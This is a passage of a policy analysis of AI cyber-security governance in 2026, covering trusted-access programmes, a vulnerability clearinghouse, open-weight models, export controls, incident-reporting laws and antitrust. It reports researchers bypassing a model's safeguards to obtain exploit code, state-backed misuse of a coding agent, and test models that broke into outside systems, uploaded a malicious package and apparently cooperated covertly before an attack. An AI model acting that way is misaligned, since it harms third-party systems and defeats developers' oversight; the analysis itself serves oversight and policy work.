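The June expansion of Project Glasswing added power, water and healthcare organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

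Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Anthropic could sell the model's other abilities to everyone while restricting the dangerous ones. The August change went further. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of these products receive a result, such as a suggested patch, and cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This lowers the risk, but some remains because a patch shows a skilled reader where the flaw was. Anthropic says its scanning product is for code that customers own, which is a sensible limit if the company can enforce it.

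Mythos 5.2, the current version, is still available only to vetted organisations. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is 68% less than Mythos Preview cost in the spring ($25 and $125). As prices fall, more attackers will be able to afford access, so identity checks will matter more.

### OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders

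OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Members may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Participants include US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to CAISI and UK AISI so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

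OpenAI designed its programme to reduce friction for defenders while still blocking prohibited uses. Anthropic thought its model was too dangerous to sell openly, so it began with a short list of important organisations and added others later. Both companies now vet defenders and promise stronger safeguards as models improve, but an applicant rejected by one can still apply to the other.

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

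Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to the best models has become a competitive advantage in cyber security, and that developers help decide who gets it. Security companies outside Anthropic's Project Glasswing had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were partners from the first day. Amazon, another early partner, is a major investor in Anthropic. There was good reason to include all three, since many organisations depend on their products, but excluded rivals had to take Anthropic's word that it chose them for that reason.

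The June order lets the government help choose trusted partners when a developer takes part in the voluntary framework, but the White House text does not define a trusted partner, explain how to apply or say how to handle disagreements. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

One possible criterion is how many people an attack on an organisation could affect. Anthropic has already used it, estimating that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large software suppliers. The order also asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, but hardly any of them would qualify. Most would gain more from a supplier that patches their software quickly than from using the model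 themselves, because they have few staff who could act on its findings. NIST could therefore write separate criteria for organisations that make widely used software and those that only run it. The makers need the model, while the others need early patches and help installing them.

The government already influences access outside the framework. It approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June, and it helps Anthropic review every application for the Specialized level. A rejected applicant may not know whether the company or the government objected. Giving applicants written reasons would help, as would publishing how many organisations in each industry and country applied and how many were accepted.

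### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

If 50 companies scan the same open-source program, the volunteers who maintain it may receive 50 reports of the same flaw. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which ones to fix first. The government launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source groups and infrastructure companies take part, and Anthropic has promised to join.

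The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. A clearinghouse can remove duplicates and rank the rest, but someone still has to write the patches. Anthropic's new $35 million fund for open-source security consists of credits for its models, which will help volunteers draft patches but won't pay them to check the drafts.

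Companies also take a legal risk by joining. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank submitting vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The submission would show that the bank knew about the flaw, which could look bad if an attacker exploited it before the bank fixed it.

Gold Eagle also collects details of unfixed flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief. They would also be valuable to the NSA, which the order requires the Treasury to consult about the clearinghouse. The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities it discovers or keep them for intelligence work. Companies would have more reason to take part if the government promised in writing to tell the software's maker about every flaw they submit by a fixed date.

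### A precedent from gene synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers for years. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home address. Several leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure. Each company compares an order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks the customer's identity. If either check raises a concern, an expert asks what the DNA is for and may refuse the order. The company also keeps records in case investigators need them.

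Screening is largely voluntary, and companies that skip it save money. To reduce that advantage, the Biden administration decided in 2024 that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen. The Trump administration ordered a revision of those rules in May 2025.

Even suppliers that screen orders can miss a customer who splits an order among several companies. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and sent them to 38 companies, 36 of which shipped the fragments. Each company saw only its own part of the order. AI developers have the same problem when a user divides an attack into harmless-looking requests and sends them to different models.

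DNA companies can hold a suspicious order for a day while an expert reads it, but users expect an AI model to reply within seconds. AI developers therefore have to use software to judge most individual requests, and can reserve careful human review only for applicants and the most suspicious patterns of use.

### What a good check would achieve

Suppose 100,000 people apply for trusted access and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants but also rejects 2% of the legitimate ones.

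| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 97,902 | 1,998 |
| Malicious | 10 | 90 |

The check reduces the number of malicious users from 100 to 10, but about 96% of the people it rejects are legitimate. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, and it would be unfair for developers to report rejected applicants to each other or the police as suspects.

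The check stops one malicious user for every 22 legitimate ones it turns away. It is worth having if a malicious user would do more than 22 times the harm that a legitimate user suffers from losing access. That seems likely for a model that can break into companies, since most rejected users can still use an ordinary model.

Suppose a stricter check would catch 95% of malicious applicants but reject 10% of legitimate ones. It would stop five more malicious users and turn away 7,992 more legitimate ones, or about 1,600 for each extra malicious user stopped. This might be justified for a model that can help attack a power grid, but hardly for one that helps analyse malware. This is a reason to have several levels of access with different checks.

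Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If all the rejected applicants in the example did so once, with the same odds, 1,958 of the 1,998 legitimate ones would get in, but so would nine malicious ones, nearly doubling the number of malicious users from 10 to 19. In practice, a criminal may learn from the first rejection, while an honest researcher without the right documents will fail again for the same reason. A person rather than software should probably review second applications.

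### Open-weight models

None of these checks works on an open-weight model, because the developer can't see what users do with it or take it back. Removing the model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

The case for openness is still strong. Scientists can study an open-weight model's inner workings as well as its answers, and can repeat an experiment years later on the same model. Businesses can choose among many companies to host it, which keeps prices down. A hospital can use it to investigate a cyberattack without sending confidential records to the developer.

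Defenders also sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic made Fable 5 block many requests that were probably harmless so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. Independence from a few firms is also valuable. Fable 5's users lost access on the evening of 12 June, but a company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected.

One reason to limit the release of model weights is that a developer cannot take them back if the model proves dangerous, whereas waiting three months and finding no problem loses only three months. Publication also ends defenders' head start, since attackers get the model on the same day. In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them yet. This was reasonable at the time, when no model could do what Mythos Preview did in 2026.

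Developers can make some open-weight models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers from EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere reported in 2025 that a model trained without certain biological texts remained poor at the subject even after considerable further training. This approach is less promising for cyber security, because the understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers also helps it find flaws.

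Officials should compare a new model both with the models people can already download and with a fixed level of capability, such as being able to take over a standard test network. The first comparison is commonly suggested because blocking a release that adds almost nothing would achieve little. The second is needed because small increases add up. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is 63% more capable than the model available at the start, although no single release looked important.

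A developer whose model is well ahead of anything available could host it first and publish the weights later. Defenders could use the hosted version in the meantime to find and fix flaws. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early version of this, though its main aim was to watch for misuse.

### How far open models trail the frontier

The value of any such delay depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable model. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber security. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. According to the House committee, NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

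The committee concludes that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in critical areas such as cyber security. But Mythos Preview came out in April, so the gap is five months, which is within AISI's range and does not show that open models are catching up. The comparison also covers only one skill and was made by an American competitor. American developers had released stronger models by September, including Mythos 5.

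For the owner of an old, unpatched computer, however, the gap matters less than what attackers can download. In April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell to the public. Five months later, people could download a model from Zhipu that was about as good at building exploits. Anthropic had forecast in June that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but Zhipu's model matched Mythos Preview in this one skill after about three.

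### The House report on Chinese models

The committee's figures come from a joint report of 20 November 2026 by two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. Over seven months, their staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

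The chairs found that American companies choose these Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on price and performance. They compare the models to Huawei's cheap equipment, which spread through American phone networks despite a warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. AI models may be harder to trace because people can rename them and build them into other products. The press release for the report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

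The comparison with Huawei fits the risk of dependence better than the risk of misuse. A company that builds its products around a Chinese model could suffer if the licence changes, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The model could also have hidden flaws. But barring American companies from using Chinese models would not stop a foreign criminal from using one.

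In the report's own example from South Korea, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which AI models the banks could use would not have protected them.

The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Promoting American open models would address dependence on Chinese ones but could increase misuse, since a model good enough to replace them would be just as useful to attackers. If the government pays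 for such models, it should also require their developers to test them before release.

The chairs say that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy the models' abilities. Identity checks on heavy users of hosted models would make this harder, so the checks could protect developers' investments as well as the public.

### Export controls on AI models

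An export control on AI can apply to a model's weights, to dangerous information in its answers, or to any use of the hosted model from abroad. The first American attempt covered only weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the control list. The rule exempted any model weaker than the best open-weight one, so its scope would have shrunk as open models improved. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

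The second attempt was much broader. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The department probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

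The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

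The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including much weaker ones, and that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. This account comes from the company under restriction, but it is detailed, and the government never published a comparable one. On this evidence, withdrawing both models from everyone was out of proportion to the danger.

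The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein explains that export law has not traditionally treated the use of American software over the internet as an export, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models rather than any particular dangerous answers, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access does not count as a release. Whatever its legal basis, a control based on nationality is a poor way to prevent misuse, because it cuts off foreign defenders but not American criminals.

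China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict overseas deployment of listed models but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which is almost the reverse of the American order in June. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

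If China refused licences for its strongest open models, people elsewhere would have less capable models to download, and the United States would get much of what it wants without doing anything. But American companies that rely on new Chinese models would lose out. Neither country can count on such refusals, since the draft seems designed to let most open releases continue.

### What one country can achieve alone

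A country acting alone can delay the spread of an ability that others do not yet have. Suppose defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every three months. If attackers get an equally capable model after five months, 31% of the machines are still vulnerable. If an export control delays the attackers by two more months, that share falls to 20%, so about a third of the machines that would have been exposed are patched in time.

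The benefit disappears if the control also slows patching. Suppose it cuts off so many foreign defenders that patching half of the machines still unpatched takes four and a half months instead of three. Attackers still get the model after seven months, but 34% of the machines are vulnerable by then, which is slightly worse than with no control. Software makers and open-source volunteers work in many countries, and Americans use their software. An export control meant to prevent misuse should therefore exempt vetted foreign defenders from the day it takes effect.

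## Reporting misuse and sharing warnings

Tests and access checks will sometimes fail. When they do, whoever notices the danger has to warn the people who can act on it, who often work for a different organisation. For example, a developer may see a customer preparing to attack a hospital but have no contact there, while the police may know about a criminal gang but not which AI model it uses.

### What developers may need to report

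A developer may have to report a dangerous ability it finds in a model, misuse by a customer, or a safety or security incident of its own, such as the theft of model weights.

The developer's own testers usually discover a dangerous ability first, often before outsiders know that the model exists. The developer can delay the release, but only outsiders can protect the banks or DNA suppliers that the ability threatens. Reporting the ability could hold up a valuable product, expose trade secrets, or even break the law. A tester whose model works out nuclear secrets might face prosecution for receiving them, and proving that a model can design an illegal drug might mean making the drug.

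A developer that hosts its own model is also likely to be the first to see customers misusing it. With an open-weight model, a cloud company or the victim may find out first. The developer can close an account, but only the police can arrest anyone and only the victim can secure its network. Privacy is the main obstacle to reporting, because US law limits when an online service may give customers' messages to the government without a court order, except in emergencies. A developer may also worry about accusing an innocent customer or admitting that its safeguards failed.

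Developers should be the first to know about their own incidents, though in 2026 a victim went public before the developer responsible did. A developer can contain the damage on its side, but victims have to check their own systems. Developers may not report incidents because they fear lawsuits, embarrassment or government action. The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 over one technique for bypassing its safeguards, so a developer could reasonably fear the same response to an honest report.

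Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales and legal claims. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the truth comes out and costs it $50 million. The expected cost of silence is $15 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not report. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, which adds $300,000 to the expected cost of silence. The fine would have to exceed about $16.7 million to change the decision.

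Legal protection for companies that report could have the same effect by bringing the cost of reporting below $15 million. Raising the chance of discovery above 40% could also work. Discovery is already likely when a model attacks another company, since the victim may notice. It is much less likely when only a few employees know about a model's ability, so whistleblowers matter most in those cases. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans retaliation against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

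### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities

People who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and give it time to write a patch before they publish anything. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would adapt this practice to AI. Its authors interviewed 66 experts and arrived at roughly these steps:

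1. Someone finds evidence of a dangerous ability. The finder could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinating office in the US government, using a standard form.
3. The coordinator works out what sort of danger it is and how urgent, then passes the report to the agency in charge of that risk. CISA, the cyber defence agency, would lead on cyberattacks, for example.
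4. The agency checks the finding with a standing group of other agencies, companies and experts. It takes the most serious cases to the National Security Council.
5. Everyone who can reduce the danger acts before the finding becomes public. The developer might restrict the model while power companies patch their systems.

A single office spares researchers from having to know which agency handles which danger. The proposal leaves the response to specialists, because an office that receives reports about both viruses and computer networks will not be expert in either.

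Early warning helps only if attackers do not yet know about the ability or cannot get a model that has it. An ability found in an open-weight model after publication is therefore much harder to handle, and the agencies would have to act quickly. The experts also complained that nobody had defined a dangerous ability precisely. Without a precise definition, companies might report everything because they feared punishment for silence, or very little because they feared the consequences of reporting.

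Under the proposal, the office would need an estimated 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The annual cost is small compared with that of a major cyberattack, but it is nearly as much as the budget of CAISSI, the government's AI testing body.

The United States has built only parts of this system. In 2024, Executive Order 14110 required developers to send some test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles individual software flaws, and California collects incident reports. No office is responsible for receiving every report of a dangerous ability and passing it to the right agency.

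### The encryption warning of December 2026

Developers and the government nevertheless followed most of the proposed steps in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the encryption used on the internet has mathematical weaknesses. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

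The government went public on 2 December. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (ONCD is the Office of the National Cyber Director) said that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. It told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the call the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

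The agencies' warning gave defenders something useful to do without revealing to attackers which systems were affected, but withholding that detail also left people unsure how worried to be. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The agencies could have reduced the confusion by publishing separate advice for ordinary businesses at the same time.

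The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret. Secrecy about the methods is easy to defend, but without the dates outsiders can't judge how promptly the companies reported or how long the government waited. The wait matters because the NSA could use a weakness in common encryption for its own spying. Nothing suggests that it delayed this warning for that reason, but a limit on how long officials may withhold such a finding would reassure companies and allied governments. Officials could still ask for an extension when there was no fix.

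### How Anthropic handled a spying campaign

Misuse by a customer calls for a faster response, since the attack may already be under way. In November 2025, Anthropic described one such case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in mid-September and spent ten days working out the scale of the operation.

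Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases, and Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It also improved its detection methods and published a report on the attacks about two months after noticing the activity.

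Anthropic could do all this because the model ran on its own servers. Even so, some break-ins had succeeded before it stopped the group. Several security researchers complained that the public report left out the technical traces that other companies need to check their own networks. Such details go out of date quickly, and publishing them can tip off the attackers, so it makes sense to send them privately to defenders within days and publish a general account later. Outsiders could not tell how much of this Anthropic had done.

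### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

Anthropic published that report voluntarily, but laws in California, New York and the EU now require some reports. New York's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
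| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |

New York's shorter deadline adds little burden for developers, because both states let them amend a report as they learn more. The reporting period also starts earlier there, so a developer can't put off reporting until its investigation is complete.

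The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California and New York both define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
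- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the first three, a developer has to report only after somebody has been harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell either state until the theft led to an injury, although a warning would be most useful on the day of the theft. The 2025 spying campaign would probably not have required a report either, since nobody reported injuries or damage on that scale.

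The rules also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, so the rules would not require Anthropic to report even serious incidents involving them. California encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily.

Discovering a dangerous ability does not count as an incident, but large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. That is slow for a warning, because in that time cyber gangs can do a lot of damage and developers can release several new models.

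The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It includes a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Listing theft separately avoids the biggest gap in the American rules, but not every developer has signed the code.

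These reports are more useful if others can learn from them. California and New York both keep individual reports out of public records, which should make companies more candid, and let officials share them with other agencies. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and New York will do so from 2028. But if only a few developers have incidents, readers may easily guess which company a summary describes.

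### Models that entered outside systems during tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The public therefore learned of the attack from the victim before hearing from the developer.

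Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cyber security tests. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

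Nobody at the developers wanted the models to attack real companies, so these incidents were not misuse. But the owner of a hacked system needs the same quick warning whether the cause is a criminal or a badly run test.

More information came out slowly. A month after Hugging Face's announcement, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described new evidence that OpenAI's agents had been covertly cooperating before the attack, and members of Congress demanded urgent action. OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in mid-September and revealed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

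California's reporting law had been in force since January, but it probably did not require most of these disclosures. The known cases involved no deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found no deception in its four cases. OpenAI's case is less clear, because covert cooperation between agents might count as deceiving the developer. Companies were mostly deciding for themselves what to tell the public and when. Once one company had disclosed a case, the others had more reason to check their own records, and they no longer risked being the only one with bad news.

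*AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that by late September, AI companies were examining "tens of thousands" of security incidents, some involving government websites. Many may be trivial, but someone has to check. If officials received 20,000 reports and spent an hour on each, the work would occupy about 12 of the 15 people in the coordinating office proposed in 2024 for a year. Developers should therefore sort incidents before sending them. They could report any entry into an outside system to its owner and the government within a day, and send a monthly count of attempts that never left the test environment.

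### The task force's early-warning system

In October 2026 the White House assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, to build a federal reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

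The task force has not published a deadline, however, so companies can't tell what counts as delayed. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The category "jailbreaks" is also far too broad. Users and researchers constantly find ways around safeguards, and most of the results are harmless. A better rule would cover techniques that work on many dangerous requests, or that someone has used in a real attack.

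Putting a Pentagon official in charge could discourage the most useful reports. The Pentagon buys AI models and has been in a dispute with Anthropic over their military use, so a developer might fear that admitting a failure would lose it a contract or weaken its position in a negotiation. The 2024 proposal called for an impartial coordinator and listed several candidates, including CAISSI's predecessor. It noted that companies might worry less about reporting to NIST because NIST is not a regulator.

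Aviation offers a good model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not punish an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection gives pilots a reason to report quickly that the threat of punishment alone would not.

AI developers could have similar protection for honest mistakes, though not for reckless ones. Anonymity would be harder, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Officials could instead promise in writing that they won't use promptly filed reports in contract decisions, and will share them only with agencies that need them to reduce the danger.

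A published federal rule could also save developers from reporting the same incident several times. New York can accept federal standards in place of its own if they are at least roughly as strict. The state could hardly do that if the federal terms were secret, as they are for the White House's testing framework.

### Sharing warnings with competitors

A customer banned by one developer can open an account with another, so developers also need to warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly for this purpose, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying AI abilities. The agreement covers only members, so a small open-weight developer outside the forum might never hear about a gang that members had already caught.

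Antitrust law makes some of this cooperation risky, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A company can warn a rival about a criminal's accounts without depriving ordinary customers of anything, but an agreement to delay new models for six months would keep products from them, however good the reason. Agreements on common safety tests are harder to judge, because the companies could choose tests that a newcomer would struggle to pass.

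On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements, so the case may well fail. But it could make company lawyers nervous about safety meetings unrelated to a slowdown.

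Eleven days later, leading developers signed the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's support does not protect them from antitrust claims. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' informal approval of a scheme to raise prices would not have made it legal.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

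Regulators can issue guidance without waiting for Congress, and guidance is less likely to give companies cover for fixing prices or shutting out rivals. In 2014, they issued guidance saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, so it would not remove the risk that worries companies now.

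Congress could remove the antitrust risk for sharing warnings alone. A 2015 law let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law, though Congress allowed it to lapse for about six weeks in late 2025. A similar law for AI could also cover dangerous biological abilities and techniques for defeating safeguards, while expressly excluding prices, customers and release dates. It should let developers outside the Frontier Model Forum receive the warnings.

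## Settling terms when the government is a customer

A government that buys AI regulates the developers it depends on for a product, and it may also be the user whose conduct a developer wants to limit. Officials negotiating a contract can therefore threaten a developer with their other powers, and a developer that wants contracts may hesitate to oppose a rule. Emil Michael, who is building the federal system for reporting AI incidents, also negotiated with Anthropic over military use of its models and wrote the memo that justified blacklisting the company.

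Parts of the same government can also treat a developer differently. In April 2026 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was removing the company's products as a security risk.

### The Google protest of 2018

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In spring 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in "the business of war", and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, an exclusion it dropped in February 2025. The data-analysis company Palantir became Maven's main software supplier, and Maven grew into a system for choosing targets.

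Surveys suggest that most AI specialists object to particular military uses of AI rather than to military work in general, despite the impression the protest gave. Anthropic took the same position in 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States in 2019, and about three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers the same year for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of these, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Both surveys are old, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

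### The contract and the two uses Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, based mostly on uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

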